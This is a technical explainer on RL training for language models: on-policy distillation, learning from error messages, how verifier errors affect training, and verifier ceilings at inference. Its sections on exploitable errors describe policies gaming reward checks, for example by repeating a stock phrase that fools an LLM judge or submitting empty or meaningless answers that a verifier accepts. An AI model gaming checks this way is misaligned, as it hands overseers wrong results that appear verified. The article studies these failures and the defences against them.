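1. The student writes attempts at a set of problems, as in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher reads each attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. It doesn't generate any text, so this is fairly cheap.
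3. Each token gets an advantage equal to the difference between the two log-probabilities.
4. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.

Write $\pi_T(y_t)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $y_t$ after the same problem and the same earlier tokens. The advantage of that token is

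$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}$$

The average of this over the student's choices is the negative KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so the update makes the student more like the teacher on text the student writes.

In the cookie problem, after "8 dozen", the student divides by 16 with probability 0.75 and multiplies by 12 with probability 0.25. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98, an attempt that divides gets an advantage of ln(0.02/0.75) ≈ −3.6 at that token, and one that multiplies gets ln(0.98/0.25) ≈ +1.4. The advantage is about zero on the opening, where the two models agree. GRPO would give every token of a wrong attempt the same advantage of −0.58, or zero if all eight attempts were wrong.

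The wrong answer itself may get no penalty. Once the student has written "8 / 16 =", the teacher would also continue with 0.5. In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began mistaken lines of reasoning, and the wrong final answer went unpenalised because it followed from the text before it.

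On-policy distillation is neither verifier-based nor verifier-free under Setlur and colleagues' definition. It gives the model feedback on its own attempts, which a verifier-free algorithm doesn't, but that feedback measures agreement with the teacher rather than correctness.

### How much cheaper is a teacher?

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two kinds of feedback on a model with eight billion parameters. Both runs started from a checkpoint already trained with SFT on teachers' outputs and used only mathematics and programming problems. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

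| Training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% |

LiveCodeBench is a collection of contest programming problems. Distillation did better on all three benchmarks with a tenth of the computation.

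The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also claims that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of problems with at least one success in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 AIME, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so each rise represents one additional problem solved.

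Thinking Machines Lab repeated the distillation with a similar student. After SFT on 400,000 examples, the student scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about two million examples to reach 70%. On-policy distillation took one-ninth as much compute as that additional SFT if the examples were already available, and about one-thirtieth as much if the teacher had to generate them.

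In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Including savings from shorter attempts and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation. A run that used only one mathematics problem, with 5,120 attempts at it, also came close to the teacher's AIME score. Thousands of token-by-token comparisons with the teacher can teach a model much more about how the teacher reasons than the correct answer to one problem could.

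*DeepSeek-R1* had earlier reported a similar advantage for ordinary distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's written traces. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was trained instead by SFT on the 800,000 samples made with R1. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 40.2% with reinforcement learning and 57.2% with SFT.

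### The cost of the teacher

These comparisons leave out what it took to produce the teacher, which usually included training with correctness labels. In the experiment with a fresh copy, distillation used up to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning, but it needed the model that reinforcement learning had produced. Thinking Machines Lab's interpretation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that passing on a strategy takes much less computation than finding one.

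Training R1 took 147,000 GPU hours after pretraining, including the run without SFT and the creation of SFT data. If a teacher took that long to train and each student saved about 16,000 GPU hours, as in the Qwen3 comparison, it would take around nine students to offset the teacher's training. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two companies with different models and hardware. It also understates the benefit of distillation if the developer wanted the large model anyway.

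Large developers now often train specialised teachers for on-policy distillation. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V4 by training a separate expert for each domain, with SFT and then GRPO, and merging the experts into one model through on-policy distillation. Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These teachers are usually the same size as the student, so what the student gains from them comes from their extra training. The GLM-5 team used an earlier checkpoint as the teacher to recover skills that the model had lost between stages of reinforcement learning.

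### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

A teacher's benchmark score poorly predicts how much a student will learn from it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had already learned from R1's traces. The first teacher was the same student after reinforcement learning, and distilling from it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. The second was a seven-billion-parameter model that had also learned from R1's traces. It scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student did not improve.

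Li and colleagues then used the small model that had been through reinforcement learning as the student and the seven-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Although the teacher still scored higher, the student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. Distilling from the student's own earlier checkpoint had almost exactly the same effect. They conclude that the student copies the teacher's way of reasoning, and that a larger model trained on the same data may add nothing new. On-policy distillation can therefore erase what a model has learned from correctness labels, because its objective doesn't include correctness.

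Teachers also become less useful as attempts get longer. Li and colleagues let a teacher take over from the student partway through an attempt. After 1,000 student tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points, presumably because the teacher was continuing text unlike anything it would have written. Training worked best with attempts limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. Token-level scores would help most on long attempts, where Ord's argument about sparse labels is strongest, but a teacher's scores are least reliable there.

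Individual scores can also be extreme, because the penalty grows without limit as the teacher's probability for a token approaches zero (*Residual Advantage*, 2026). If the teacher had given "divide by 16" a probability of one in a million, the advantage would have been −13.5 instead of −3.6. A correct but unusual step could receive an equally large penalty.

A student can sometimes outperform its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters trained with a variant of the method outperformed a teacher with eight billion on logic puzzles, while ordinary on-policy distillation left the student below the teacher. The same variant raised the score of a student with 1.7 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates. GRPO reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after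 240. However, the teachers were larger models that had already been trained with GRPO for 105 steps, so the total compute was not necessarily lower.

### Using both kinds of feedback

A developer with a teacher and a checker can use the teacher first. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways and then gave every version the same reinforcement learning with checked answers. The average scores on eight text benchmarks were:

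| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| SFT on correct teacher solutions | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| on-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

Distillation added 7 points to the final result, though it barely changed the score at first. SFT looked slightly better at first but lowered the final result.

The success rates before reinforcement learning don't explain this, because they were about the same with and without distillation. Either way, the model solved about 80% of a set of training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and about 54% of groups of eight attempts would have included both correct and wrong ones. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, the two versions should have learned about equally well. Dong and colleagues suggest that distillation moved the student closer to the teacher's range of plausible next steps without narrowing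 its predictions to one. At words that steer the reasoning, the student's entropy was 1.05 after distillation and 0.24 after SFT, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to try after SFT.

In a similar experiment with a model that also handles images, distillation improved the final average by only 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone. Dong and colleagues also tried forward KL there, which averages over the teacher's preferred tokens instead of the student's and so penalises the student for neglecting them. It gave a slightly worse model before reinforcement learning (60.2 against 60.7) but a better one afterwards (64.9 against 63.0), so choosing the distillation method by its score before reinforcement learning would have led to the worse final model.

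Another option is to use the checker to decide when to trust the teacher. Li and colleagues found that, in a random pair of one correct and one wrong attempt, the correct one has the higher average token score from the teacher about three quarters of the time. The teacher and the checker therefore still disagree on many attempts. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) drops an attempt from training if it is correct but has a negative average score from the teacher, or is wrong but has a positive one. For instance, a student might solve the cookie problem by working out that each batch gives everyone 1.5 cookies. If the teacher assigns this method a low probability, ordinary distillation discourages it, while the filter drops the attempt so that training doesn't discourage the method. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also makes each update depend on whether the checker and the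 teacher agree.

### Learning from error messages

Many checkers have access to more information than they return. When a unit test fails, the program that runs it has the input, the expected output, the actual output and often the line that caused an error. A 0/1 reward discards all of this. Suppose the policy writes a function for the cookie problem and the test returns "expected 6, got 0.5". The answer is too small by a factor of 12, which strongly suggests that the function is missing the conversion from dozens.

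In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) turn such messages into token-level feedback without a separate teacher. The policy writes an attempt, and the environment returns a message. The same model then acts as the teacher, rereading the attempt with the message added to its prompt, along with a successful attempt from the same group if there is one. With this extra information, the model gives some of the original tokens a lower probability, and training moves the policy towards these revised probabilities.

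Training Qwen3-8B with this method on 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Training and evaluation used the same problems, with half of the tests held back during training, so the result is better evidence of how quickly a model can master a given set of problems than of how well it would do on new ones.

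Part of the gain comes from the messages and part from scoring tokens separately. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores so that each attempt got a single number, as in GRPO, the method still beat GRPO but by less. They also tested the method on science and tool-use tasks where the environment returned only a 0/1 reward, using successful attempts as feedback for failed ones. Its average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

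The method depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. It was only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and worse than GRPO with an older 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding GRPO's advantage estimates helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

Messages can help most when success is very rare. Hübotter and colleagues selected programming problems that the base model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, or less than about one in 2,000 per attempt. Reinforcement learning from 0/1 labels can't begin on such a problem until the model happens to solve it. Hübotter and colleagues updated the model after each failed attempt, and reached the same chance of finding a solution as repeated sampling with a third as many attempts.

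## What happens to training when the check is wrong?

A check's false-negative rate is the share of correct attempts that it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review of 58 studies that these rates matter less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

### Which mistakes does each kind of check make?

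The review gives these measurements:

| Check | Usual mistake | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | rejects correct answers | rejects 7–14% of correct answers in mathematics, 42–65% in general science |
| Unit tests | accept wrong programs | a known wrong patch passes on 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs |
| Language model as judge | accepts wrong answers | accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500 |

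*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections. Several models answered the problems, and GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right about 99% of the time or more. But the simplest checker rejected 22% of a strong model's correct answers on the hardest collection. One checker rejected an angle of 45° because the reference answer was π/4. The checkers rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

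A checker's settings also greatly affect which answers it accepts. In Xin's audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites. One configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, so rule-based checkers can produce false positives too.

Unit tests accept wrong programs because they try only a few inputs. If the only test for the cookie function has 16 people, a program that always divides by 16 will pass. Stricter tests can reject correct programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of the replacement tests that a language model wrote for software tasks were defective and rejected the known correct patch.

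Lean checks proofs reliably, but the formal statement may not express the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

Model-based verifiers can also be too strict. One reward model in the review rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

### How random errors weaken the signal

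Suppose that errors are random, so the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Write $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate. A correct attempt then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average, and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. If the policy solves the problem with probability $p$, the average reward is $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting this as the baseline gives the average advantages:

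$$\text{correct: } (1-\rho^-) - (\rho^+ + Jp) = J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+ - (\rho^+ + Jp) = -Jp$$

With a perfect check, these would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply the expected update by $J$.

Cai and colleagues, whose figures Gupta and Joshi report, measured both kinds of check on MATH-500. Applying their error rates to the cookie problem, which the policy solves 25% of the time, gives:

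| Check | False negatives | False positives | $J$ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| rule-based | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | +0.67 | −0.22 |
| language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | +0.38 | −0.13 |

Errors in the check also change the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which GRPO divides by. In a large group, the update would be 93% of its normal size with the rule-based check and 44% with the language model check.

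The updates also become noisier relative to their size. In the toy model with one adjustable number, estimating the update to the same relative precision would take about a third more attempts with the rule-based check and 3.5 times as many with the language model.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a check's errors affect a whole training run. The outcome depends on $J$, the rate at which the check rewards correct attempts minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones. If $J$ is positive, the policy moves towards correct answers, and errors mainly slow it down. With $J = 0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect check. If $J$ is zero, the average update is zero. If $J$ is negative, training makes the policy worse.

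They also derive an exception for training with a KL penalty, where a weaker reward signal can't move the policy as far from its starting point. Errors in the check then slow learning and also lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts.

### Do real models follow the prediction?

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the test results at chosen rates. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on separate validation problems:

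| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show whether the runs with errors would eventually have caught up.

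False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formula for the late stage of training, but that formula predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains the result better. When a model rarely succeeds, a check with only false negatives accepts very few attempts, which makes the standard deviation small and the advantages large. For a problem the model solves one time in eight, the expected first update with groups of eight is about 25% larger with 70% false negatives than with 70% false positives.

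By the same calculation, false positives do less harm than false negatives when the model usually succeeds. This might explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues, cited in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), found false negatives more damaging on the easier GSM8K problems.

Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review are partly consistent with the theory. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards on 50% of questions, which makes $J$ zero, the model learned nothing.

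The effect of a wrong check depends on the model and the training recipe as well as on $J$, which describes the average signal from the check. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring the clip recovered about 6 points in a short test. One Qwen model improved even with completely random rewards, where $J = 0$.

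### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The formula for $J$ assumes that every wrong attempt has the same chance of being accepted. Suppose instead that a judge accepts anything containing a certain stock phrase and is otherwise perfect. At first, the policy writes the phrase in 1% of its attempts, without solving the problem. It solves the problem in 25% of its other attempts. If training makes the phrase more common and changes nothing else, the results are:

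| Attempts with the phrase | Average reward | True accuracy | False-positive rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 25% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 13% | 57% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 3% | 92% | 0.08 |

An audit before training would find the check almost perfect. But writing the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while trying to solve the problem earns 0.25 on average. The phrase therefore starts with an advantage of +0.74. As training makes it more common, the false-positive rate rises. Random false positives can't cause this rise, because no particular behaviour makes them more likely.

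A phrase that works on every problem is especially easy to learn because every problem reinforces it. A correct solution to the cookie problem helps much less with a geometry problem. Large batches also make rare triggers easier to find. In a run that scores 8,192 attempts per step, about 82 attempts in the first step would contain the phrase.

Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in the check for arithmetic tasks. Accuracy ended at 0.6% with one trigger word and levelled off at 64.3% with another, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because solving the problems earned more reward.

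Policies also find triggers that nobody planted. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock opening. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, training on math problems with a language model judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

A policy can also learn to avoid predictable false negatives. For example, when a checker required boxed answers, policies learned to box theirs. This takes some training, but the policy still has to solve the problem.

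### A more accurate verifier that made training worse

Huang and colleagues tested whether a better check would improve training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and compared a rule-based checker with a hybrid. The hybrid applies the rules first and uses a language model only if they reject the answer, so it keeps every correct answer the rules accept and can recover some that they wrongly reject. The language model was an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that received the reference answer and the policy's answer.

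Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0% before training, 55.0% after training with the rules and 57.3% after training with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% more time, but training longer with the rules alone did not reach the same accuracy. When the training problems covered general science, the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, and a hybrid check led by 3.6 points on a separate science test, compared with 2.3 points in mathematics.

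Finetuning the language model on about 20,000 examples of correct verification made it a better verifier by two measures. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

The finetuned verifier did worse in training. To detect reward hacking, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers. For about 450 steps, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. Then the reward jumped while the grades fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit nearly empty answers or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

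The best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely above the rule-based result, and accuracy later collapsed. On a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, the best result was 55.5% with this verifier and 58.7% with the rules alone.

The earlier accuracy test missed this weakness because it contained ordinary answers, so Huang and colleagues built a second test from 471 problems and 13 kinds of deceptive answer. One group of misleading openings fooled the verifier 21.7% of the time before finetuning and 35.0% after. The policy never exploited the original verifier during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that it was too weak to find these openings and that a stronger policy might have found them.

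Finetuning doesn't always have this effect. A verifier of the same size, finetuned by other researchers, raised the Skywork-OR1 result to 60.6%. Another finetuned verifier, xVerify, grades answers without writing out reasoning. It almost never marked the deceptive answers correct, and in training its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grades. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunities to influence the verdict. This is plausible, but the verifiers also differed in size and training data.

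### When rules cannot recognise the answer

A model-based verifier is most useful when one correct answer can take many forms. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 249,000 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. A rule-based checker can reject a correct answer of this kind because its terms are in a different order.

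They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on this collection and on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly simple numbers or expressions. The average scores on a range of mathematics and science tests were:

| Check used in training | Mostly simple answers | Complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| rule-based | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| small finetuned verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

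The choice of check hardly mattered on simple answers. On complex ones, training was far more effective with the strong general-purpose model, while training with the small verifier left the policy worse than before. The same small verifier had outperformed the rule-based check in Huang and colleagues' Skywork-OR1 experiment, so a verifier's good results on one kind of problem may not carry over to another.

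Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the verifiers with human judgements on 168 difficult cases. The small verifier accepted 93% of the correct answers and about 15% of the wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.78. Random errors at those rates should only have slowed learning. The decline suggests that the policy found errors it could exploit, or that the verifier was much less accurate on the policy's own answers, but the experiment doesn't show which.

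GPT-OSS-120B also produced the reference answers for the complex problems, by majority vote over eight attempts. Its success as a verifier may therefore depend partly on recognising its own way of writing answers. The final tests used problems from other sources, so the improvement was not limited to problems that GPT-OSS-120B had written.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Systematic false positives don't always lead to collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang ran five pairs of runs for 400 steps each and had fixed the main analysis in advance.

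The original tests raised the average training reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the larger test sets scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The leak in the original tests inflated the reward without causing a comparable loss of ability.

Some of the apparent false positives came from faults in the larger test sets. Zhang checked all 2,821 that had earned a reward and confirmed that about 48% were wrong programs. Most of the rest were acceptable programs that the extra tests had rejected for other reasons, such as invalid inputs.

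The false positives did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang concludes that training with these tests failed to correct the model's existing mistakes but did not teach it to exploit the tests. The errors that the tests missed also differed from task to task, so probably no single habit could earn rewards on all of them.

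Even with the better tests, training improved the models by only about 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so a leak that erased most of that gain would have made only a small difference to the scores. Two other models of about the same size showed similar patterns. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find exploits that these did not.

### Which flaws does a policy exploit?

In most experiments, the "true" reward is also an imperfect check. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this by using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The model must state the decision and cite the features that caused it. The program can determine which features matter in each case by testing every combination of them.

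They trained a model with four billion parameters for 150 steps against several damaged versions of this check, while the exact version scored every attempt. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on rule sets it had not trained on:

| Check used in training | Final true score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.84 and 0.91 | the model improved |
| asks only whether the cited features are enough to explain the decision | 0.67 and 0.64 | it cited irrelevant features |
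| asks only whether the relevant features are present | 0.69 | it cited irrelevant features |
| asks only whether the decision is right | 0.71 | almost no training signal |
| misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.82 | learning weakened slightly |
| misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.68 and 0.65 | learning failed |
| uses an outdated copy of the rules | 0.88 and 0.84 | little harm |
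| uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.87 | little harm |

Where there are two scores, they come from separate runs. The first two damaged checks did not penalize irrelevant features, so listing many features was the safest way to earn the reward. The check on the decision alone already gave almost every attempt full marks, so on 137 of the 150 steps all attempts in the group had the same reward and the model received no update.

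The outdated rules often misjudged how good an explanation was, but this did little harm because they usually ranked explanations correctly, and the update depends on how attempts compare with one another. The language model judge also ranked explanations fairly well, and its scores were slightly low on average. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of misranking, checks that scored explanations too high did more damage than checks that scored them too low.

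In a replication with different software and models, the check that asked only whether the cited features were enough did harm in all ten repetitions, and the harm was statistically clear in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. None of the explanations tested, including differences in numerical precision, accounted for the gap.

### What can developers do about it?

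A hybrid check is a simple way to recover correct answers that would otherwise be rejected. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points with one, though training took a quarter longer. TinyV, a similar method covered in Gupta and Joshi's review, uses a small model trained for this task. It gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. Both methods still depend on a model, and the policy might learn to produce wrong answers that the model accepts. A more accurate checker may also improve the policy very little. xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but in an experiment by xVerify's developers, replacing Math-Verify with it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

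**Correcting for known error rates.** If errors are random, developers can replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

which averages 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones. For the language model judge on MATH-500, an accepted attempt would count as 1.32 and a rejected one as −0.67. The division by $J$ also magnifies the noise, so the method becomes unreliable when $J$ is small.

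Cai and colleagues also tested a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of rejected attempts to a small model. The score rose from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format, but it rose only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that the policy could exploit.

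Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted quite well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the problem. The audit requires only 4,000 programs for 250 tasks, but it needs a second set of tests and can't find exploits that the untrained model never produces. In another study in the review, Rajan repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60.

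Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing whether a verifier ranks pairs of attempts correctly and whether it scores attempts too highly on average. They could measure both exactly for their task because they could write attempts with known faults. For mathematics or code, developers would need trusted labels for the test attempts.

**Training the verifier on deceptive answers.** *AdvJudge-Zero* searched for text that fooled a judge, then finetuned the judge to reject it. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses caused by false positives recurred. However, a new search found text that fooled the finetuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.

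In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, using a perfect check on every tenth step let policies that would have levelled off keep improving, though more slowly. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. If people have to supply the trusted labels, checking half of all steps may cost too much.

Comparing the reward with a separate check can reveal hacking. Huang and colleagues discovered the hacking by regularly grading a sample of answers with GPT-4o, which costs much less than grading every attempt. When the two scores diverge, a developer can stop training or return to an earlier checkpoint. The comparison doesn't prevent hacking, though, and it fails if both checks make the same mistakes, as Moshkov and colleagues' verifier and the jury of models did at IMO 2026.

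## What does verification save at inference time?

Generating tokens costs money, and verification can reduce this cost in two ways. Training on correctness rewards can make a single attempt more likely to succeed within the token budget. A verifier available at inference can also choose among several attempts, so that only one of them has to succeed. Setlur and colleagues measured an eightfold saving in tokens on MATH from choosing among attempts.

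An answer key provides only the first saving, because it doesn't cover a user's new question. A trained verifier can provide both. So can unit tests, if the problem comes with them, and proof checkers, if the problem comes with a formal statement.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. With a perfect check to pick out a correct answer, eight attempts would succeed 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, of the time, and three would succeed 49% of the time. Training that raised the model's success rate from 20% to 49% would therefore make one attempt as successful as those three. The developer pays for training once, while extra attempts cost money on every question.

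This arithmetic applies to a single problem, and applying it to a benchmark's average success rate can be misleading. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a Llama model that solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

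### Why false positives set a ceiling

Now suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, and a program samples until the verifier accepts one. Each attempt has an 18% chance of being correct and accepted (0.2 × 0.9) and an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted (0.8 × 0.1). The accepted answer is therefore correct 18/26, or 69%, of the time. More compute doesn't raise this figure, because the program stops at the first acceptance. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong attempts, the figure would be 96%.

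For a limit of $N$ attempts, Iyengar gives the chance of returning a correct answer as

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\Big(1 - (1-s)^N\Big)$$

where $a$ is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and $s$ is the probability that it is accepted at all. In the example:

| Attempts allowed | Perfect check | 1% false positives | 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
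| 4 | 59% | 54% | 48% |
| 8 | 83% | 78% | 63% |
| 16 | 97% | 92% | 69% |
| no limit | 100% | 96% | 69% |

The ceiling also depends on how hard the problem is. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the same two verifiers have ceilings of 48% and 8%. The ceiling is therefore lower on hard problems, where people most want extra attempts. Training helps here too. If it raised the success rate from 20% to 50% and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, the 69% ceiling would rise to 90%.

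False negatives matter much less when there are no false positives. A proof checker that rejected half of all correct proofs would raise the expected number of attempts from 5 to 10, but anything it accepted would still be correct.

### Evidence for the ceiling

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether weak models could match strong ones by making repeated attempts. They sampled at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 50 for each MBPP task. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then ran much larger test sets to find which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Many of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

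They also found that if accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even when compute is free. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where false positives are more common. In the example with a 20% success rate and 10% false positives, even one attempt isn't worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times (18/8) as much harm as accepting a correct one does good.

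Wrong programs from strong models are harder to detect. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The strong model can still have the higher ceiling because it writes fewer wrong programs. If the tests accepted wrong programs at those rates and accepted every correct one, a strong model that is right 90% of the time would have a ceiling of 97%, and a weak model that is right 10% of the time would have a ceiling of 88%.

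A trained verifier's error rates depend on the threshold, the score that an attempt needs for acceptance. The ROC curve $T(F)$ shows the share of correct attempts accepted, $T$, when the threshold lets through a share $F$ of wrong ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, for a smooth curve that starts at zero, accuracy with unlimited compute approaches

$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + (1-p)}$$

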